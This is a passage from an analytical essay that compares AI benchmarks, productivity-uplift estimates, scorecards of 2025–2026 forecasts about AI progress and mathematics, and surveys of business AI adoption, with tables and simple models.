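People also have to check the output. In the same trial, developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Suppose a job takes a person H hours, checking the AI's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is usable with probability p. Someone who tries AI first and redoes failed work by hand spends, on average:

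expected time = c + (1 − p) × H

AI saves time only if p is greater than c/H. The table gives the expected hours for a job that takes seven hours by hand.

| Chance that the AI's work is usable | Checking takes 1 hour | Checking takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25 | 8.25 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 3.7 |

If checking takes three hours, a system that succeeds a quarter of the time makes the work slower. Even a perfect system could make this job only 2.3 times as fast if a person still checked everything. The formula overstates the benefit of AI because it assumes that the person catches every mistake.

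### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from October 2025 test AI on the kind of work people are paid to do, with humans judging the results. OpenAI built GDPval from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

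| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations; experts graded 220 | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, building designs, videos, games |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation, comparing unlabelled work | Three evaluators per project |
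| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best result in October 2025 | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5%, the AI agent Manus |

A reader could conclude from the first result that AI had almost caught up with professionals, and from the second that it could do almost no paid work. Different systems scored highest, but both tests included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of systems explains little of the difference in results.

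The kind of work explains more of the gap. Many GDPval tasks involve writing and ordinary office documents, which suit language models. The Remote Labor Index has many design and audiovisual projects, where an AI system must look at or listen to its own work to notice mistakes. In some architectural projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. AI did much better on the index's few projects in writing, logo design and simple data visualisation.

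Freelance projects can also fail in more ways. One missing or corrupted file can make an otherwise good project unacceptable, and longer projects usually have more parts. Evaluators judged 46 percent of the AI deliverables poor in quality, 36 percent incomplete and 18 percent corrupted, with some in more than one category. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The GDPval score is also less definite than it looks, because it counts ties as successes and expert graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94 percent of the time, but agreeing was easier since almost every attempt failed. OpenAI has an interest in a high GDPval score, but a competitor's model came first, which makes this less of a concern.

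In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both tests rise. But they don't think high scores would show that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. GDPval supplies the full context for each task, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve working in a team or talking to the client.

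AI's score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). The Decoder attributes that result to Anthropic's Fable 5 and gives 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. According to a Center for AI Safety announcement reposted by HumanProgress, the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Some of the gain may have come from that.

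Manus's score of 2.5 percent fairly described what AI could do with these projects in October 2025, but it was weak evidence about the following year. By July 2026, the best system scored about six times as high, though it still failed about five projects in six.

### Software that is cheap to check

Even within programming, AI's ability varies greatly with how easily someone can check the work. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, estimated the size of this effect in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He compared 50 percent time horizons across three kinds of work. The last column applies his ratios to METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

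| Kind of software work | Horizon compared with METR's tasks | If METR's figure is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to check, with little need for new ideas | About 20 times as long | 240 hours, or six working weeks |
| METR's tasks | The same | 12 hours |
| Ordinary tasks inside AI companies | A half to a third as long | 4 to 6 hours |

When work is easy to check, an AI company can automatically reward a model for millions of correct answers during training. The model can also write and run its own tests as it works, fix whatever fails and repeat the process for days, so a bad decision matters less if a later test exposes it. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, but the AI system usually can't run the scoring program while it works, and solutions to many of the unsolved tasks are harder to improve step by step.

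Greenblatt tried using AI on two software projects that he thought would require 3 to 30 years of human work. With one or two hours of written guidance and occasional reminders, the AI did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. On a difficult AI research problem, the same setup made only about a week's progress because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas.

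If his ratios are right, the same model's horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the most favourable software work than on ordinary company tasks. People may therefore judge the model correctly on their own work but be wrong to generalise from it. A programmer who watches it copy a large program in a few days will think METR's figure badly underrates AI, while a maintainer who rejects half of its bug fixes will think benchmarks overrate it.

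The factor of 20 is one researcher's estimate, based partly on his own experiments and partly on unpublished results. He had previously expected a factor of four, and thinks more than 100 is plausible. The other ratio conflicts with Naam's much larger estimate of the gap between METR's tasks and company work. Naam also found that the gap is growing, while Greenblatt sees little sign of rapid growth.

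He also thinks most AI research is hard to check, because experiments take a lot of computing power and interpreting them takes judgment. AI that is excellent at writing software that is easy to check might therefore speed up AI research only moderately until it improves at other work.

### What programmers report about their own speed

METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust the average uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, because developers in the trial who had just spent weeks using AI were wrong even about whether it had helped. Lifland and colleagues partly base their forecasts on that reported uplift.

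A reported speedup can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose AI makes some tasks ten times faster, and a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on them. Without AI, the same work would take 130 hours, so she can truthfully report a speedup of 3.25 times. But if those tasks were making charts and tools that she wouldn't otherwise have made, her research may have advanced hardly any faster.

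To separate speed from value, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about both between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

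Records of actual work don't depend on people's memory, but they still don't show how valuable the work was. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long 5,305 of its staff's coding sessions would have taken without AI. By its estimates, the seven people involved would have needed 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR treats these factors as rough upper limits on their true productivity gains.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. His simplest model is:

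uplift = M^b

M is the factor by which code output rose, and b is the share of their working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and b is one half, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. This assumes that a line of code written now is as useful as one written before AI. In METR's first trial, developers seemed to write about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing M by 1.8 to adjust for this lowers the uplift to 2.1. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

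AI progress also depends on computing power, so it speeds up by a smaller factor than researchers' work does. Kwa cites a formula of Greenblatt's in which the overall speedup, with computing power fixed, is researcher uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8, and the survey's staff average of 4 would speed it up by about 2.1. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace. If both the formula and that statement are right, the staff average is too high.

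If respondents exaggerate consistently, the trend in their answers is still informative. METR's respondents put their value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later. The gain above 1 rose from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. They expected 2.5x by March 2027, which would be much slower growth. The 2025 estimates came from memory, but the same people answered for both years. Anthropic's earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents each and its later one had 130, so some of the rise they show may reflect who answered.

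Evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports also suggests that time savings from AI are growing. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, using language models to estimate how long each change would have taken without AI. The share of days on which a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, by this estimate, rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later. These estimates are upper limits on time saved, but Epoch AI applied the same method to both years.

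Uplift has probably risen, but these sources give different rates. Anthropic's surveys imply that the gain doubles every two months, while METR's imply every seven. Kokotajlo's simple uplift model requires about 4.25 more doublings from August 2026 to reach an Automated Coder, which would take under nine months at Anthropic's rate and about 30 months at METR's.

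## 2025 to October 2026: How recent forecasts came out

Forecasts of the Automated Coder can't be scored yet, but many shorter-term forecasts from the past two years can now be checked. People who follow AI closely predicted 2025 benchmark scores fairly well. Progress in 2026 was faster than most groups expected, especially in mathematics. Several company leaders made claims about AI's general ability or its use at work that were wrong or came true late.

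### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

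Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
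| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (latest month × 12) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

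On the five benchmarks, about four in five ranges contained the result, which is what good calibration requires. The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this involved some luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 percent. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30 percent below the eventual result, and those made after it had a median about 10 percent above.

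Participants overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they expected them to rise almost to the maximum, as scores had on earlier benchmarks. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had lowered the scores, but the flaws OpenAI later found probably made 88 percent unattainable. Some participants expected companies not to disclose high scores on Cybench, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

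Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time.

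The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey showed participants a starting figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the actual rate was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still far below the actual result.

Cotra, who came third, overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue. She noted that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness. This group therefore did not generally underestimate progress on 2025 benchmarks.

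### LEAP's panel and its short-range record

AI Digest's participants volunteered, but the Forecasting Research Institute chose whom to invite to LEAP, its monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

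The institute found its experts through citation counts, top-rated conference papers, lists of contributors to leading AI models, and the staff pages of policy institutes. About 7 percent of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists completed a survey, and others joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28 percent of respondents but 14 percent of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies were underrepresented, at 8 percent of respondents compared with 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed.

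Each LEAP question comes with past data and a resolution criterion. For quantities, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. The institute pays more for accurate forecasts, which AI Impacts does not. Panelists seem to take the work seriously. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Even so, AI overtook some of their forecasts within months.

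| Measure | Forecast made | Median forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mid-2025 | 75% by 2030 (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80 percent time horizon | April to May 2026 | By the end of 2026: 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |

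The FrontierMath result that Todd reported passed the experts' median for 2030 more than four years early. Only 23 percent of experts had expected a score of 90 percent or more by then. Todd, himself a panelist, predicted in August 2025 that the score would be 32 percent by the end of 2026. AI Digest's participants, a less expert group, had already predicted a higher score for the end of 2025, so the long-range forecasts were not too slow simply because nobody could have seen the trend.

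The jump in programming scores is weak evidence of how much programming ability improved, because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, or five problems, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Each solved problem adds almost 7 points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, which was clearly too low.

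The time-horizon forecasts were out of date almost at once. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, came three days before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this passed the public's median for the end of the year and came within half an hour of the expert and superforecaster medians. The median expert gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, which would take less than ten months even at METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months.

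### The question about other panelists

The institute initially misreported one prominent LEAP result. Its original report said the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. LEAP had asked experts to predict what percentage of its panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, when offered "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" as descriptions of the preceding years.

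A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average expected share is:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The most likely share, however, is 10 percent. Readers wanted to know the 20 percent figure, but her best answer is 26 percent if the penalty is the squared error, as it was in LEAP, and 10 percent if the penalty is the distance from the outcome.

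titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that many respondents probably answered the simpler question instead. The full question ran to more than three pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even "slow" progress included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, so panelists who expected less had no suitable option.

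The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question, saying that nobody could objectively score a direct one because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. titotal accepts that scoring matters but would ask experts for both their own probability and a prediction about the panel. Asking for both seems better, because two people with opposite views of AI can predict the same vote. The error doesn't affect LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores, but the 23 percent is poor evidence of what experts believe about AI.

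### Mathematics, the largest miss

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. Four weeks later it released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and, like Navier–Stokes, was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

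In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one of these problems, or substantially helping to, by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The median forecast from the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was later still, at about 2054.

In their written reasons, panelists with low forecasts argued that contest problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and needs new concepts. Todd had made a similar mistake by expecting a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Panelists with high forecasts thought that mathematics suited AI because its results can be checked, and that larger versions of existing systems would be enough. They were right on this point, at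 least for mathematics.

People also relied too much on how often the problems had been solved in the past. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the 25 years since the prizes were announced. If solutions arrived at random at that rate, the chance of two or more in a given year would be less than one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the people and tools working on the problems stay much the same, but they had changed considerably by 2026.

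Some panelists had a better reason for low numbers. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the question about 2027 will almost certainly resolve "no". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had spotted this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. These are the Brier scores that he and the experts would get:

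| Date in the question | How the proof counts | Experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | LEAP's rules: not yet solved | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 2027 | Solved on publication | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 2030 | Clay Institute accepts it by then | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2030 | Clay Institute takes longer | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Mayland's forecast for 2027 will earn an almost perfect score because he read the rules carefully. If it had been a prediction of what AI would do by then, it would have been almost as wrong as possible. His forecast for 2030 was better than the experts' but may score worse, because the one earlier prize was awarded more than seven years after publication. A panel's official score can therefore improve without its view of AI getting any better. The date of the proof is a better test of how well people foresaw progress in mathematics, and by that standard nearly all these forecasts were much too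 low.

The experts had one strong clue. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Mayland considered this statement the biggest influence on his forecast, although he had to judge whether it was hype. Panelists also had a contrary view from the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Hassabis was right about the problem, and his estimate was about two months too early, but a rival company published the solution.

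Some other forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, records that Aidan McLau, who posts about AI online, gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. None did. Cotra underestimated AI as late as January 2026, when she listed writing a publishable paper from scratch for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal among the things AI probably still couldn't do by the end of the year.

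### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies seldom state probabilities or resolution criteria, so a verdict on their claims depends heavily on the wording.

| Claim | Made | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI will be writing 90 percent of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | False by that date |
| Amodei: AI "may" be writing essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Untestable |
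| Sam Altman, OpenAI: the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Untestable as worded; false without "may" |
| Elon Musk, xAI: AI is "increasingly likely" to surpass any single human's intelligence | December 2024 | End of 2025 | False on any ordinary reading |
| Hassabis: Google DeepMind will solve a Millennium problem | January 2025 | Mid-2026 | False for his company; about two months late for AI |
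| Anthropic: "powerful AI" will emerge | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a blog post from late 2025, judges that the prediction hadn't come true, although AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to their projects. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so for them the prediction seems to have come true late. If he meant programming in general, it was false by its date. The prediction also suggests a larger gain in speed than Anthropic's employees reported in autumn 2025. They said AI made them only 20 to 40 percent faster, since much of the code it wrote was easy or disposable.

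AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's claim as missed. Programmers were using agents at work in 2025, so the first agents had arguably "joined the workforce" by December. But the second half of the claim is harder to meet, and in October 2025 the best agent completed only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Altman's claim also used the word "may", so it could not be wrong, and a forecaster who hedges this way deserves no credit if the event happens.

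The same test counts against Musk, because a system that fails almost all ordinary freelance jobs has not surpassed every human's intelligence, even if it knows more facts than anyone. Musk also gave a probability of about 100 percent that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. No evidence available in 2024 could justify near-certainty, so the claim was hype even if it turns out to be true.

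Anthropic's prediction is the most important because it came in a formal submission to the US government, and the company described what it meant. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". It would also work on its own for days or weeks, in millions of copies. Redwood Research turned this into something testable. The prediction is false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do any of these things:

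- carry on AI research at least as fast without humans as with them
- do virtually all the remote work in a typical company's scientific research
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The company's statements leave its confidence unclear, because "we expect" suggests more than 50 percent and "could", which it used elsewhere, suggests less. The Redwood post assumed the company meant about 50 percent, but its own estimate was 6 percent. It also set out the progress needed along the way, so that the prediction could be checked earlier. AI would need to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, then fully automate their work by December.

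Progress seems to have fallen between the two views. Most 2026 estimates of uplift are around 2 to 2.5, below what Anthropic's date required, although the company's staff reported 4 in April. But the sceptical forecast was too slow. Its author used METR's long-run trend to predict time horizons of about 16 hours at 50 percent success and three hours at 80 percent by the end of 2026, and METR measured horizons of that length in May. AI has also proved unsolved theorems, which is one part of Amodei's description, and the prediction could still come true in the remaining months.

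### Was everyone except company leaders too slow?

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. He thought superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts somewhat better. In his view, company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what leaders predict will happen in six months takes six to 18 months.

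The evidence largely supports him on benchmarks and mathematics for 2026, but less so for 2025, when AI Digest's participants overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cotra overestimated them on most benchmarks. *AI 2027* is another exception. Nobody at an AI company wrote it, yet the AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace it predicted. Todd fairly counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, but like the company leaders, it predicted faster progress than occurred.

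His ranking of the groups is also doubtful. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the slowest progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But in LEAP, their forecasts for the Millennium problems by 2030 nearly matched the experts', and they expected longer time horizons sooner than the experts did.

Any scorecard drawn up before the forecasts' deadlines will overrepresent forecasts that were too slow, because only those can be proven wrong early. If one panelist predicts that a benchmark score will reach 50 percent by 2030 and another predicts 100 percent, a score of 60 percent in 2026 proves the first forecast too low, but nobody can prove the second too high until 2030. This bias affects both the LEAP questions about 2030 and Todd's comparisons with forecasts for the end of 2026. It does not explain misses as large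 as FrontierMath, where AI passed the median forecast for 2030 in just over a year.

The groups also answered different questions. Most of the resolved forecasts from experts and superforecasters concern tests with definite answers, on which AI has improved quickly. The leaders' best-known failures concern general intelligence or work in ordinary companies. On AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard, only one of five settled predictions came true, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were about radiologists, programming, agents at work and AI smarter than any human. The website says it selects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be overconfident, and it uses AI models to check some of its verdicts, so its low success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. But the difference between mathematics and the other subjects fits the other evidence. Hassabis, a company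 leader making a claim about mathematics, was nearly right. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd's rule for company leaders is too loose to be much of a test. It allows any date from early 2027 to early 2031 for Anthropic's prediction, which looked about two years ahead, and any date up to the end of 2027 for Musk's one-year claim. The rule is a useful warning against dismissing what company leaders say, but it can't show that they were only slightly wrong.

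The record of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, also varies by subject. He had a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on a set of varied tasks, and predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks that prediction correct. But when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", and advances of that kind followed.

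## 2022 to 2026: Forecast and measured adoption

Forecasts of AI adoption are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores, because published adoption rates differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three well-run American surveys from the end of 2025, which can all be right because they measure different things. One found that 18 percent of firms used AI, another that 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, and the third that 78 percent of the labour force worked for firms that used AI.

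### Firms, workers and frequency of use

The percentage of firms using AI counts a corner shop and a national bank equally. If nine shops have 10 employees each, a factory has 910, and only the factory uses AI, then 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 91 percent of the workers work for a firm that does. In the US, companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most.

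Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are probably the biggest reason for the gap. They can't explain all of it. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the bureau's own survey by employment, the share rose from 18 to 32 percent, still far below 78 percent. The 78 percent comes from a survey of senior executives, who may know of more uses than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI. Census respondents may also leave out minor uses, and about one in ten answers "do not know".

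How often people use AI matters as much. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers reported using generative AI at work, but only 12 percent reported using it daily. Questions about households produce higher figures. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) gives as its headline finding that 57 percent of Americans have used AI tools, but the Census Bureau had asked whether anyone in the household had used them in the past two months.

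The table compares four regular surveys. The Census figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of Census Bureau data by the consultant Kent Applied. The figure for American workers comes from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports the European Union results. The consultancy McKinsey published its survey in *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026).

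| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Representative sample of US employers | AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks | 25.0%, early November 2026 |
| Gallup | Random sample of US employees | Using AI at work a few times a year or more | 53%, August 2026 (daily: 16%) |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least 10 employees | Using AI technologies "to conduct their business" | 20.0%, 2025 |
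| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89%, May to June 2026 |

McKinsey's figure is the least useful for estimating how many companies use AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 36 percent of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all firms. McKinsey's often-reproduced chart, which starts in 2017, also combines four definitions of AI adoption. At first, to count as an adopter, a company had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale, but now regular use in one department is enough.

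Payment records don't rely on people's memory, but they have gaps. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, found that 55.9 percent of its American business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. Those customers aren't typical of all firms, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the data miss free tools and AI features inside other software.

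Small changes in a survey's wording can also change its results substantially. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. When it asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the share rose to about 18 percent almost immediately. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 42 percent of small and medium-sized European companies use "AI and algorithmic management", about double Eurostat's rate. Algorithmic management includes scheduling and monitoring software that may contain no AI, and most of the companies counted as users described their use as limited and experimental.

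The Census Bureau changed its question again in October 2026, after the White House told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Businesses now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording seems to have made little difference so far. The share of businesses reporting use was 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change, and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two surveys.

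The chart that Willison was updating had drawn attention in September 2025. The investment firm Apollo had used the Census data to argue that large companies' use of AI was falling, because the share of firms with at least 250 employees that used it had slipped from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. A two-point dip over a few surveys was poor evidence of a reversal. Under the broader question, that group's share rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40 percent in October.

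### The diffusion curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The usual model is the logistic curve:

share of users = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the date, m is the date when half the population uses the technology, and k sets the speed of adoption. On a logistic curve, the odds of use, meaning the number of users divided by the number of non-users, grow by the same factor, e^k, every year. If 10 percent of firms use AI, the odds are 1 to 9. If the odds double each year, they become 2 to 9 after one year, or 18 percent of firms, and 4 to 9 after two, or 31 percent.

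The table continues this example and adds a second curve, which also starts at 10 percent but assumes that only half of all firms will ever find AI useful. On that curve, the doubling applies to the ratio of current users to firms that will adopt AI later.

| Years from start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm eventually uses AI | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% |
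| Half of firms eventually use AI | 10% | 17% | 25% | 33% | 40% | 44% |

The curves are less than two points apart after one year, which is within the noise of most surveys, but 34 points apart after five. Early data therefore can't show where adoption will level off, even if the curves have the right shape.

Eurostat found that the share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 8.1 percent in 2023, then to 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. A logistic curve fitted to the first two figures would have predicted only about 8.5 percent for 2025. Fitting such a curve assumes that the product stays the same while more people take it up, but firms were adopting something new after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

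Since 2023 the curve has fitted better. The EU odds grew by a factor of 1.8 in the first year and 1.6 in the second. In the United States, the Census share under the broader question rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, so the odds grew by an annual factor of about 1.65. Adoption is higher in Finland. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a year, which means the odds there doubled.

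National averages combine industries at different stages of adoption. In early May, about 40 percent of American firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the EU's information and communication sector, the share was above 60 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal.

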